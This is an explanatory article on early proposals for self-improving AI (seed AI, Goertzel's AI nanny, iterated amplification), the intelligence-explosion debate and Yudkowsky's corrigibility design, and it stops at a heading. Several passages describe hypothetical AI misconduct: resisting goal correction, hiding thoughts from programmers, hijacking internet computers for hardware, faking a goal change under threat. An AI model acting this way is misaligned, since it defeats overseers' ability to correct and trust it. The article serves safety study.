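# Seed AI, the AI Nanny, and Iterated Amplification: Three Early Proposals for Using One AI System to Reach a Safer, Stronger One

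## What problem were these proposals meant to solve?

Seed AI, the AI nanny and iterated amplification are three early proposals for using one artificial intelligence (AI) system to reach a safer and more capable one. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing about seed AI by 1998. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed the AI nanny in 2011, and Paul Christiano developed iterated amplification with colleagues at OpenAI, mainly between 2016 and 2018. Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Christiano each wanted some assurance about a *successor*, meaning a later, more capable system that an earlier one helps to build, train or supervise.

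All three proposals addressed the same problem. People can check the work of an AI system weaker than themselves, but they need another reason to trust a stronger one.

### When nobody can check the work

People can check work that they could do themselves, as a teacher does when marking a pupil's sums. They can also check some work that they could never do, as when a weak chess player sees which grandmaster won. Much work can't be checked in either way. The owner of a small shop who cannot tell whether a tax adviser's scheme is clever or reckless relies on the adviser's qualifications and record, and on the likelihood that other experts would catch a fraud. If an AI system were more capable than every expert, no expert could be relied on to catch it in a fraud, and a good record on easy jobs would be weak evidence of how it would handle hard ones.

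In machine learning, where a program learns its behaviour from examples or rewards instead of following rules written by a programmer, the same difficulty appears as a missing *training signal*. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a post by Christiano and Dario Amodei, defines this as a way to evaluate how well a system is doing, so that it can learn. For some tasks, a computer can produce the signal, for instance by counting the score in a game of Go. For others, a person has to provide it, by labelling photographs or judging how well a car drives. But for tasks such as designing a city's transit system or managing the security of a large computer network, no single person can perform the task or judge the result.

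*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls these tasks "beyond human scale". Long-term results may eventually provide some evidence, as several years of economic growth do for an economic policy, but a system learns very slowly from feedback that takes years to arrive. A shortcut is to train on something measurable that usually goes along with what people want. The paper's example is using user satisfaction as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society. A system that optimizes satisfaction scores hard enough may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

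That is a failure of *alignment*. An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users intend. It can still make mistakes, just as a loyal assistant can misread a map while trying to help.

Alignment can fail in two ways. *Outer alignment* fails when the training target doesn't express what people want. *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates this with a scene from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom keeps fetching water until the room floods. *Inner alignment* fails when the trained system doesn't pursue the target. For example, an owner who rewards a dog for staying off the sofa has chosen exactly the right target, but the dog may learn to stay off only while somebody is in the room. The owner can't discover this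 by staying in the room to watch. Good behaviour under test is therefore weaker evidence of alignment than it looks, and weaker still if the system understands the test better than the tester does.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The classic argument for expecting systems far stronger than people comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966, though later writers usually date the paper to 1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design better machines, and the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

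Writers now use *superintelligence* to mean roughly what Good had in mind, a system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, since it cannot draft a contract or plan an experiment. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defines a superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

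Chalmers also broke Good's argument into steps. He supposes that people design AI₁, the first machine more intelligent than any human. AI₁ is better than people at designing machines, so it can design a machine, AI₂, that is more intelligent than any that people can design. People designed AI₁, so AI₂ is more intelligent than AI₁. Repeating this step enough times leads to superintelligence.

For the repetition to work, Chalmers needs every later machine to exceed its own creator's intelligence by at least δ, the gap between AI₁ and its creators. This requires that a gain in intelligence always bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the *proportionality thesis* and regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. It could fail because intelligence has a ceiling, or because more intelligent systems are not always better designers. Returns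 might also shrink. In Chalmers's example, a gain of 10 per cent yields only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Compounded indefinitely, these gains level off about 21 per cent above the starting point, so there is no intelligence explosion.

He replies that the thesis only needs to hold for one kind of system through a limited number of steps, say a hundred, provided that those steps add up to superintelligence. This is a much weaker requirement, but it is still a claim about how quickly design problems get harder, and Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not settle it.

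In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much further improvement a system gets from each improvement it reinvests in itself. He compared this return to the multiplication factor *k* in nuclear physics, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces through fission. With *k* below 1, progress dies out. With *k* slightly above 1, it compounds much as an economy does, though perhaps far faster than today's; Yudkowsky cited the economist Robin Hanson's prediction that the world economy would take between a month and a year to double. With *k* well above 1 and little delay between rounds, a single system might race ahead by rewriting its own software or getting more hardware. The delay matters as much as the size of the return. The first nuclear pile had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because it depended on a small share of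 neutrons that arrive late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given the same *k* on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky leaned towards the explosive case but left the size of the returns an open problem.

These scenarios differ in the speed of their *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In a slow takeoff, people can find and repair one system's flaws before the next system arrives, while in a fast one, the first system's flaws may be impossible to correct by the time anyone notices them. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated online in late 2008 whether generally intelligent AIs would be able to improve their own capabilities. The idea of an intelligence explosion has had prominent defenders since, but the philosopher Thorstad says that it has the support of a minority of AI researchers, though not a trivial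 one.

Good saw that an intelligence explosion raised a question of control. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the outcome might be Utopia or extermination, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. Good (1962) added that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better one to replace it, and suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

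In his best-known line, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers and Yudkowsky both leave off this condition when they quote the line, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it. The condition leaves the problem of control to the machine, so people would depend on a system they cannot check to tell them how to check it.

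The checking problem can arise without an intelligence explosion. It begins as soon as a system outperforms its *overseer* (the person, model or combination of the two that judges or demonstrates its behaviour) at one task where the quality of the result is not obvious. The speed of takeoff determines how long people have to deal with the problem.

### The three proposals

Seed AI was the first of the three proposals. Yudkowsky (1998) devoted a section to seed AIs in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a half-finished draft. In *Re: AI*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1999) said he had invented the term and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it, and so repeatedly redesigns itself to be more intelligent. In the same message, he said he was not worried that such a system would turn on humanity. He later took up that worry in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, where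 he set out to describe *Friendly AI*, his name for AI that remains benevolent towards people however capable it becomes.

Goertzel knew this work, having co-edited the book for which Yudkowsky wrote *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), but he doubted that anyone could carry out the plan soon. In a magazine article, *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he objected that nobody has any idea how to build an AI that reliably stays friendly while it rewrites itself into something massively superhuman. He proposed a mildly superhuman system that would police dangerous technology for up to 200 years while people worked on that harder problem. The journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012), responds to Chalmers, who had suggested that if no singularity (his word for an intelligence explosion) occurs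 in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that people or their machines lack the motivation to bring one about. Goertzel offered the nanny as one way this could happen. He also allowed for a nanny that prevents the singularity permanently, which is hard to reconcile with his magazine article, where he called permanent limits on new technology undesirable.

Christiano based his proposal on the machine learning of his day. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) related his idea to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, and argued that researchers could already try out candidate methods in similar systems. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of the current model, the model learns to reproduce the joint answers, and the cycle repeats. When Christiano and colleagues reported experiments in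 October 2018, they had tried the method only on simple algorithmic puzzles, and OpenAI described the idea as being in its very early stages.

Seed AI and the AI nanny both predate large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots. Yudkowsky pictured source code that a machine could read and revise. Goertzel expected the first advanced AI to have an architecture drawn from cognitive science, with explicit goals. The first task in building such a machine is to write down the right goals. Christiano instead assumed a trained model, with nobody writing the goal into it. In the 2018 paper, the goal stays implicit in how the person coordinates the copies. The model in that paper was closely based on the Transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. Chalmers had already listed direct programming and machine learning as separate routes to AI, and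 doubted that direct programming would be the one to succeed. Worries about training signals therefore apply directly to Christiano's scheme, but need some adapting to apply to the two older proposals.

### Building, delaying and supervising a successor

An existing AI system can build a successor, delay its arrival, or supervise its training. The danger to people is different in each case.

An AI system builds a successor when it does the design work, such as writing the successor's code or choosing its architecture. Seed AI centres on building, and each successor is a new version of the same system. Anyone who relies on such a system is trusting the goals it started with, and needs those goals to stay the same through every rewrite.

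The AI Nanny is meant to prevent a successor from being built until people know how to build it well. Goertzel leaves much of the research on what should follow to people working under the nanny's protection. He argues that people could trust the nanny because it would be only somewhat more intelligent than humans, have fixed goals and hold power for a limited time. They would still have to trust it with worldwide surveillance and a very large force of robots.

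Iterated amplification centres on supervising a successor, which means supplying the demonstrations, labels or judgements from which it learns. The grounds for trusting the process are that a person takes part in it and that each step is small, since the person and the copies of the model are together meant to be only a little more capable than the model that learns from them. Christiano and colleagues assume that several agents working together can solve problems better than one agent alone, but they do not need Good's assumption.

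One system may well do more than one of these jobs. A model might write part of the training code for the next model and also grade that model's answers. Its success at coding is poor evidence that it grades well. People can run the code to see whether it works, but they need help with grading because they can't judge the answers themselves.

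## How was seed AI supposed to improve itself?

In part III of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky defines a seed AI as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and *recursive self-improvement*, in which changes to a system make it better at making further changes. In the first two parts of the chapter, he describes what a general intelligence would have to consist of. In the third, he assumes that somebody has built a crude one and asks what it could contribute to its own development.

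Yudkowsky started by comparing programmers with evolution. Natural selection has no foresight, so it can't plan two changes that help together but do harm separately, as programmers routinely do. Evolution also built most of the brain before deliberate thought appeared, which may be why people can think about their thoughts but can't rewire their own neurons. The programmers of a seed AI would begin with primitive parts that already worked together as a complete but feeble mind, which could then help improve the parts.

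A seed AI could not help much at first, because a weak AI would understand its own design no better than it understood any other complicated system. Yudkowsky expected it to begin by improving small components, using simple measures of success supplied by the programmers, such as how long a memory search takes. Even that might be useful, since people find such work tedious. He also thought an AI could become unusually good at programming. People have no sense organ for code, and he compared them to blind painters working one pixel at a time. An AI with a built-in sense for code might write better programs than people do while still being less intelligent overall.

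### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky divided any process of improvement into an improver and the content it works on. In a *weakly self-improving process*, the improver stays roughly the same while the content grows. In human culture, one of his examples, knowledge has accumulated faster and faster because each discovery makes others easier, but the brains making the discoveries have hardly changed. In a *strongly self-improving process*, changes to the content make the improver more intelligent. He knew of nothing in nature that worked this way. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat had written EURISKO, a program whose rules of thumb could modify one another, including the rules that did the modifying. Yudkowsky admired the design but acknowledged that the program's results were controversial.

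In a 2008 blog post, later reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky described how an ordinary programming job could turn into self-improvement. Someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. The AI's own memory runs on the old algorithm, so it installs the new one. It then does all its work with a better memory, including its work on the next algorithm.

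He compared the difference to two ways of using the interest on a bond. Suppose a $100 bond pays $10 a year. An investor who spends the interest has received $300 after 30 years, while one who reinvests it at the same rate has earned about $1,645. In the first case, the total return *y* grows in proportion to time *t*, so *y = mt* for some constant *m*. In the second, the return grows faster the larger it gets, so *dy/dt = my* and *y* grows exponentially. Yudkowsky used the comparison to argue that a trend measured while the investor is spending the interest is a poor guide to what happens once the investor starts reinvesting it. He didn't believe that equations like these could describe a real self-improving AI.

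Some critics had called the idea circular, arguing that an intelligence can't improve the thing it is using. Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is made of parts, so high-level reasoning can redesign a low-level component, such as the memory store, without the AI ever having to improve itself as a whole.

When an AI rewrites one of its components, that component becomes partly the AI's own work. Yudkowsky called this *self-encapsulation*. If the programmers later make the AI more intelligent, it may improve the same component again, so one human improvement leads to a second improvement by the AI. The chain can easily stop there, and if the AI has rewritten only a few small parts of itself, these secondary gains will be much smaller than those its programmers achieve directly.

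For this reason he denied that recursive self-improvement was "a cheap way to achieve AI". Culture grew explosively because the human intelligence improving it was already powerful. A seed AI would start with very little ability to improve itself, so the history of culture gives no reason to expect exponential growth in its early years. He added that this history also sets no upper limit on later growth. The programmers would have to build a working general intelligence largely by hand before it could contribute much to its own design.

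### Six stages of development

Yudkowsky sorted the development of a seed AI into stages according to how much of the improvement comes from the AI:

1. The AI makes only the changes that an *optimizing compiler* could make. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, and an optimizing compiler also makes the program run faster without changing what it does. The programmers get no more from the AI than from their ordinary tools.
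2. The AI understands a handful of its components and improves them. Very occasionally, a major advance by the programmers sets off a further improvement by the AI, but the AI's work doesn't noticeably speed up the project.
3. The AI does a significant part of the work, and may even need its own programming skill to keep running. Nearly all progress still comes from the programmers' creativity. Yudkowsky called development at this stage "strongly" programmer-dominated.
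4. The AI and the programmers make roughly the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it or have more working time. Development is now "weakly" programmer-dominated.
5. The AI contributes about as much as the programmers.
6. The AI contributes more than they do.

His formal list ended with the fourth stage. He said AI researchers generally treated anything beyond it as taboo, but he named the last two stages as the obvious continuation.

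A separate scale measured how well the AI understood its own code. At the bottom, the AI can rearrange code without changing the method. Next, it can recognize that two different pieces of code serve the same purpose, which Yudkowsky thought no AI of 2002 could work out for itself. Higher up, it can invent and test new algorithms, and at the top it can invent a new mental process and fit it into the whole system. He warned that an AI able to invent algorithms might not invent good ones, so it could reach the top of this scale and still add nothing to what its programmers could do.

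### Does one gain lead to the next?

An AI that does most of the work of improving itself may still be unable to continue without people. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to climbing a ladder and asked whether reaching one rung reveals enough new opportunities to reach the next. He also compared it to a row of dominoes, where the effect of tipping the first depends on how someone has arranged the rest.

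He later put the same question in terms of the factor *k*. Suppose the programmers raise an AI's ability by 10 points, and each gain lets the AI find a further gain equal to the last one times *k*. If *k* is 0.9, the gains are 10, 9, 8.1 and so on, and the total never reaches 100. If *k* is 1.1, the gains are 10, 11, 12.1 and so on, and the total exceeds 11,600 after 50 rounds.

The same arithmetic shows that the AI can do most of the work and still be unable to sustain progress alone. At a multiplier of 0.5, the programmers' 10 points eventually bring another 10 from the AI, which corresponds to Yudkowsky's fifth stage. At 0.9, the AI supplies 90 points out of every 100, which is well into the sixth. In both cases, progress dwindles once the programmers stop. The AI can keep up the pace alone only if the multiplier is at least 1.

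A real multiplier would fall as the easy improvements ran out, and it might jump after an important insight. In 2002, Yudkowsky said that nobody had any idea where open-ended self-improvement would begin or how fast it would go. By 2008 he was more confident about its general shape. He expected the process either to peter out or to "go FOOM", his phrase for a leap far beyond human ability within weeks or hours. He thought smooth, moderate growth was unlikely because it would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

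That argument also depends on the delay between rounds, as the reaction in the nuclear pile did. With a multiplier of 1.1 and one round a year, total ability eventually grows by only about 10 per cent a year.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI might find large amounts of hardware already available. He described an AI running on a thousand processors that would need 50 years to make the changes it had planned. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet or rents a bigger cluster. Even if ten thousand times as much computing power made it only ten times as fast, it could finish those changes in five years. Every later improvement would also run on the larger system, and so have a greater effect. He expected a further jump when the AI became able to do original research in AI theory rather than just edit its own code.

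### Hanson's case for shared progress

Hanson's main objection was that progress usually comes from many small innovations by many people, so no single project is likely to get far ahead of the others. He imagined a company called UberTool that makes tools for making better tools and keeps its best work secret until it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work.

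Hanson thought that the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would improve one another. His team developed a working hypertext system and, in 1968, gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse. If mutually improving tools could let a small group get far ahead of everyone else, this group had an excellent start, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

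Hanson made the same argument about minds in a 2010 post, comparing them to cities. A city works well because people get many details right, and nobody expects one brilliant theory of cities to produce a design far better than all the others. He saw no reason to expect such a theory of minds either. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) cites J. S. Hall's related point that an AI would do better to earn money and buy improved hardware than to compete with a company like Intel at designing it. An AI that buys its improvements advances with the wider economy, and so do its rivals.

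Hanson also tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the improver matter most, he argued, then the largest past accelerations in growth should coincide with such changes. By his estimate, the arrival of humans, farming and industry each raised the growth rate by a similar factor, and he doubted that an improved way of thinking had caused either of the last two accelerations. Yudkowsky protested that Hanson was reading too much into his remarks, and that he hadn't thought of farming as a major innovation. Hanson then asked why anyone should expect a future change to the improver to speed up growth if past ones had no clear link with faster growth. He added that an AI might gain full access to its own code but lack the wisdom to change it usefully.

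### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's project had failed to take off because it was not recursive enough. Better tools helped the engineers work but left their brains as they were. He made the same point about the rest of human history, in which the brains making the improvements had stayed nearly constant.

He also doubted that a large community could do everything a better mind could. Four chimpanzees are not equivalent to one human, and a thousand scientists who talk to one another are not equivalent to one scientist who has read all their papers and can connect the contents directly. He pointed out that AI designs varied so much that one system could not use the concepts another had learned. Each would have to learn for itself, so a leading project might gain little from other projects and give little to them.

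Hanson replied that new technologies nearly always begin in a variety of incompatible styles and then settle on common standards. Later practice has favoured him on this point, since most large language models are Transformers and developers routinely build on one another's published methods. But common standards don't rule out a runaway, because a project could adopt everything its rivals publish and keep its own advances private.

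The historical evidence cannot settle the main dispute. Human brains made the improvements in every human project that Hanson cited, so Yudkowsky could fairly object that these cases are weak evidence about a system that rewrites itself. But he had no example of such a system that had taken off, and he described his own use of evolutionary history as "mere analogic reasoning".

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky tried to frame the disagreement so that evidence could settle it. He began with the sceptical case. For many problems in computer science, each equal step in performance requires multiplying the computing power, so returns grow only with the logarithm of the work put in. Suppose that 1,000 units of work yield a gain of 3, the base-10 logarithm of 1,000. Adding the gain to the work gives 1,003 units, which yield 3.0013, and further rounds add almost nothing. In such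 a world, millions of AIs as able as the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only slightly more than one of them would.

On the middle view, gains would compound gradually, no single AI would matter much compared with an economy of seven billion people, and outside research would contribute far more to an AI's progress than its own efforts would. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

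Yudkowsky's argument for explosive self-improvement relied mainly on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the earlier step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains do not seem to have become drastically harder to improve. He admitted that this version of the argument was "incredibly oversimplified". Even a careful version would show only that improvement through natural selection did not become drastically harder up to the human level. Engineers working on different hardware might reach such a point below or above that level.

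Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its assumed curve of returns and state which historical facts would contradict it. He thought this could narrow the range of opinion but did not expect it to reveal when an intelligence explosion would occur.

### Theoretical limits

Yampolskiy surveyed the arguments that recursive self-improvement must eventually stop, or can't start at all. He counted a system as recursively self-improving only if it gets better at improving itself. Inventing a faster kind of memory counts under this definition, but buying more memory doesn't. He knew of no working system in 2015 that met it.

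He could point only to software that improves itself for a while and then stops. A program that optimizes other programs for speed can be run on its own source code. In his illustration, the first pass might make it 20 per cent more efficient and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. These passes make the optimizer faster but don't give it new ways to optimize.

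Some limits apply however intelligent a system becomes. Physics restricts how much computation a given amount of matter and energy can support. Some problems have no general solution, and others, such as draughts, already have a perfect one that more intelligence can't improve. Yampolskiy concluded that any such limits are probably very far above human intelligence, so a system with finite intelligence could still look like a superintelligence to people. The limits therefore do little to ease worries about an intelligence explosion.

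Matt Mahoney proved that when a program repeatedly rewrites itself, the complexity of the *n*th version, meaning the length of its shortest possible description, grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*. Anyone could describe the millionth version by giving the first version and the number one million, which takes only about 20 binary digits to write. Yampolskiy took this to mean that such a program could gain very little knowledge. But the result concerns a program that learns nothing from outside, and complexity measures information rather than skill. AlphaGo Zero, for example, became a formidable Go player by working out the consequences of the game's short rules.

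Yampolskiy also sketched a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. If a program can rewrite itself into one that solves a certain problem, then the rewriting is part of a solution, so the original program could already solve the problem. This proves very little, because it works only by counting abilities a program could gain as ones it already has, like saying that a child who will one day learn calculus can already do it.

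The more serious difficulties are in recognizing an improvement. Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure for deciding whether an arbitrary program has a property such as being intelligent. A system that designs its successors for a purpose can avoid that problem, because it doesn't have to judge arbitrary programs. It still has to compare a version that plays better chess with one that plays better poker, and to test for intelligence above its own, which Yampolskiy regarded as an unsolved problem. People face the same problem when they try to check a system more capable than they are.

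Testing could also miss bugs that do no visible harm, and these may accumulate from one version to the next until the system can no longer judge its successors properly. Formal proof offers only partial protection. By Löb's theorem, a consistent and sufficiently powerful mathematical system can't prove that everything it proves is true, which is a problem for a program that tries to prove a rewrite will keep its goals.

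A system may also be too complex to understand itself, as a squirrel cannot understand a squirrel's brain. Yampolskiy added that a system that starts with complete self-knowledge might lose it as it grows. Yudkowsky's plan of improving one component at a time avoids some of this difficulty, since the AI needn't understand everything at once. But the highest level of self-understanding he describes, where the AI connects its idea of intelligence to individual lines of code, seems to require understanding the whole system.

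### What Yudkowsky kept

On an undated page of his website, parts of which seem to come from about 2006, Yudkowsky described everything he had written in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete", which includes the chapter on seed AI. He no longer thought the chapter's theory of intelligence was useful for building an AI, though he still considered it a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved. In the 2008 debate, he quoted his old question about what happens when computing power doubles every eighteen months and computers are doing the research, and said it now sounded "horrifyingly naive" to him.

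Yudkowsky kept the idea of a feedback loop, and the same page endorses Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. The 2008 posts restate the distinction between weak and strong self-improvement in new terms, describing natural selection and the human brain as "protected" levels, meaning that what they produce barely alters them. Yudkowsky also still believed that the first mind able to improve itself might determine the future, because such a mind would tend to preserve its original goals.

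## How could a system that rewrites itself keep its goals?

Yudkowsky's expectation that a self-improving mind would preserve its original goals is reassuring only if those goals are good and the mind knows how to preserve them. In *Creating Friendly AI*, published in June 2001, a year before the chapter on seed AI, he assumed that the programmers would get some of the goals wrong. He tried to design an AI that would help them correct their mistakes and keep doing so after rewriting most of its own code.

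### Content, acquisition and structure

Yudkowsky divided the work into three problems: making particular decisions correctly (*Friendliness content*), learning which decisions are correct (*acquisition*), and building an AI that wants to learn this (*structure*).

He imagined a planet where people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. The programmers of a traffic-control AI could give it the rule "drive on the right", which is an example of content. An AI capable of acquisition would determine that both parties ultimately want fewer accidents, and would find out which side is safer. But an AI without the right structure could work all this out and still not act on it.

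Yudkowsky considered structure decisive because, unlike acquisition and content, it is a problem that intelligence does not help solve. He thought acquisition was probably harder than structure, but that anyone who built an AI powerful enough to need Friendliness would already have solved the general problem of learning. If such an AI wanted to learn what people value, it could apply all its ability to doing so, and a mistake in the content would be a small risk because the AI would help find it. Without that desire, greater intelligence would only make the AI better at pursuing the wrong goals.

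Yudkowsky rejected the obvious alternative, a list of prohibitions. A seed AI can rewrite any of its code, so a prohibition lasts only as long as the AI has a reason to keep it. If programmers impose one that conflicts with the AI's goals, they need a second to stop the AI from removing the first, then a third to protect the second. Any increase in the AI's intelligence then threatens all of these prohibitions.

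Features that serve the AI's goals are much more likely to last. If somebody replaced a fast sorting algorithm with a slow one and deleted every memory of the original, a seed AI would eventually notice the slowness and reinvent the fast one. Yudkowsky wanted Friendliness to recover from damage in the same way. The comparison is weak, though, because the AI restores the algorithm to serve its goals, and it has no further goal that would lead it to restore its ultimate goals. He hoped that well-designed AIs would arrive at much the same ultimate goals whoever built them, since moral views depend partly on facts and reasoning that an AI can check. However, there is no test for comparing two moralities that is equivalent to timing two sorting algorithms.

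### Planning for the worst case

Yudkowsky wanted to design Friendly AI using conservative assumptions in the engineer's sense, which is the opposite of the forecaster's. In his example, a cautious forecast of a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious design for the bridge assumes ten times as much as expected, most of it fifteen-ton trucks.

He therefore assumed a takeoff lasting weeks or hours, with no human help while the AI changed. He assumed that the AI would control advanced nanotechnology, so it would not need to cooperate with people, and that it would probably succeed if it tried to hide hostile thoughts. He also assumed that the programmers would make basic philosophical errors and would get no second try, since the first version to surpass human ability had to be free of irreparable mistakes. He thought a fast takeoff was the most likely outcome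 as well as the one to plan for.

Under these assumptions, programmers could not rely on tests or later repairs. Yudkowsky admitted that the problem would be impossible under sufficiently pessimistic assumptions. He was not sure that any programming or training would survive takeoff if the system were stupid enough when it began.

### Goals as correctable approximations

An AI that is certain of its goals has a reason to resist correction. Yudkowsky described an AI with three goals, G1, G2 and G3, whose programmers decide that G3 was a mistake. The AI predicts that its future self will work towards all three goals if it refuses the change, but only G1 and G2 if it accepts, so refusing serves its current goals better.

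His solution was to make the AI uncertain about its goals. It would treat the description of Friendliness in its memory as a hypothesis about something outside itself. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the plan has an 81 per cent chance of being Friendly. The AI can raise that chance by finding out where the description is wrong, so it has a reason of its own to listen to its programmers and to avoid anything that would stop them from correcting it. Later writers call a similar disposition *corrigibility*, meaning that a system lets people correct, retrain or stop it.

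The AI then treats what the programmers say as evidence. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI starts 90 per cent confident that some action is Friendly. It expects the programmers to approve 80 per cent of Friendly actions but only 1 per cent of unfriendly ones, and to condemn 90 per cent of unfriendly actions but only one Friendly action in 10,000. If they approve, its confidence rises to 99.86 per cent. If they object, it becomes 99.9 per cent sure that the action is unfriendly. If they say nothing, its confidence that the action is Friendly still rises to about 95 per cent, because programmers are more likely to speak up about bad actions than about good ones.

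Uncertainty about goals is not enough on its own, as Yudkowsky showed with a series of imaginary conversations. A programmer tells an AI to love its parents, and it decides to turn the universe into copies of him. He tries to fix this by telling the AI that what matters is his satisfaction with its goals, and the AI proposes to rewire his brain so that he is always satisfied. The AI is now pursuing his satisfaction, which was only meant to be a sign that its goals were right. An AI that attaches probabilities to its goals can make the same mistake if it values the words that raise those probabilities rather than what the words are evidence about.

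The AI therefore had to work out why its programmers said what they did. If a programmer types "Fierndly" and then corrects it, the AI can learn that the intention matters and the keystrokes may be wrong. Later it can learn that an intention may rest on a factual error, and later still that a programmer may reason badly. Eventually it would apply the same scrutiny to its own code, treating each line as evidence that a programmer once thought it was a good idea, with no more authority than if the programmer had said so.

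Yudkowsky acknowledged that this plan is partly circular. A young AI believes programmers are reliable because programmers have told it so. If it later finds a 0.2 per cent chance that they are deluding themselves, nothing they say can raise its confidence above 99.8 per cent. Honest mistakes would do limited damage, but a deliberate lie about something basic could discredit nearly everything the programmers had taught it.

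The AI has less reason to accept correction as its uncertainty shrinks, so an AI that has become confident in a wrong description will see little point in asking its programmers. Yudkowsky expected an AI to reach a stage at which it could predict whatever its programmers would say, so their answers would tell it nothing new. It would then have to work out which advice they would have given for good reasons, and follow that. By then nobody could check whether it had chosen correctly, which would depend on how well the earlier stages had gone.

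### Safeguards the AI would accept

Since a seed AI could remove any safeguard it disliked, Yudkowsky looked for safeguards that a Friendly AI would want. He asked what a young AI should conclude if it knew only that its future self had decided to hide its thoughts from the programmers. The future self might have a good reason, but a fault in its goals is more likely. The young AI should therefore help build a safeguard that its future self could not undo.

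The most thorough version was a "flight recorder", which would log every input with exact timing so that programmers could reconstruct the AI's state at any moment. An AI that hid its intentions would have to defeat both the tools people had at the time and any they might later use to search the log. But a full replay would take as much computing as the AI had used since it was first switched on. A version needing less computing would write the AI's thoughts in readable form to storage that the AI couldn't alter. This would work only if the intention to hide something showed up in those thoughts before the AI acted on it.

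Only an AI that is already Friendly would accept the argument for these safeguards. They therefore protect against goals that go wrong later, but much less against goals that were wrong from the beginning.

Takeoff might also come too early. It becomes possible once an AI has enough computing power and enough skill at rewriting its own code, and neither depends on how much its programmers have taught it about Friendliness. In what Yudkowsky called *controlled ascent*, an AI that could take off would hold back at the programmers' request while they caught up. Before letting it continue, they would want it to be able to correct both its goals and the way it handles them. The ultimate aim was a "Transition Guide", an AI that would develop dangerous technologies safely on humanity's behalf.

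Controlled ascent needs an AI that recognizes how close it is to takeoff and is Friendly enough to wait. But Yudkowsky also made the cautious assumption that a system without general intelligence might start a takeoff, and such a system couldn't understand a request to wait. He wanted some protection even for primitive programs. When Lenat first ran EURISKO, Yudkowsky wrote, the only safeguard was that a takeoff happened to be impossible. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, by contrast, took the remote chance of igniting the atmosphere seriously enough to write a paper on it.

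### Why an agent would want to keep its goals

Yudkowsky argued that a Friendly AI able to modify itself would choose not to change its goals, because it judges each action by how well the results would fit the goals it has now. Giving itself an unfriendly goal would probably lead to unfriendly results, so it would reject the change. He later illustrated this with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse the pill because he doesn't currently want people killed and would foresee that taking it would lead him to kill.

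There are exceptions, such as when someone credibly threatens to destroy an AI unless it changes its goals. Changing them may then serve the old goals better than being destroyed, although Yudkowsky noted that pretending to change would serve them better still. An AI would also have the same reason to keep bad goals as good ones, so Yudkowsky wanted it to regard its goals as open to correction.

The larger problem is that an AI may want to keep its goals but be unable to. Gandhi knows what the pill does, but an AI that replaces its planning software may not know how the new version will behave in situations it hasn't tried, and may change its goals by accident. It may not even know exactly what its goals are, a problem that *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises for both human and artificial agents.

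Small risks add up in a system that rewrites itself many times. If every rewrite carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goals, the chance of at least one corruption after a million rewrites would be about 63 per cent. After a billion it would be practically certain. A self-improving AI would need either very few risky rewrites or a way of approving them that almost never fails. Mathematical proof looked like the best candidate for approving them.

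### The Gödel machine

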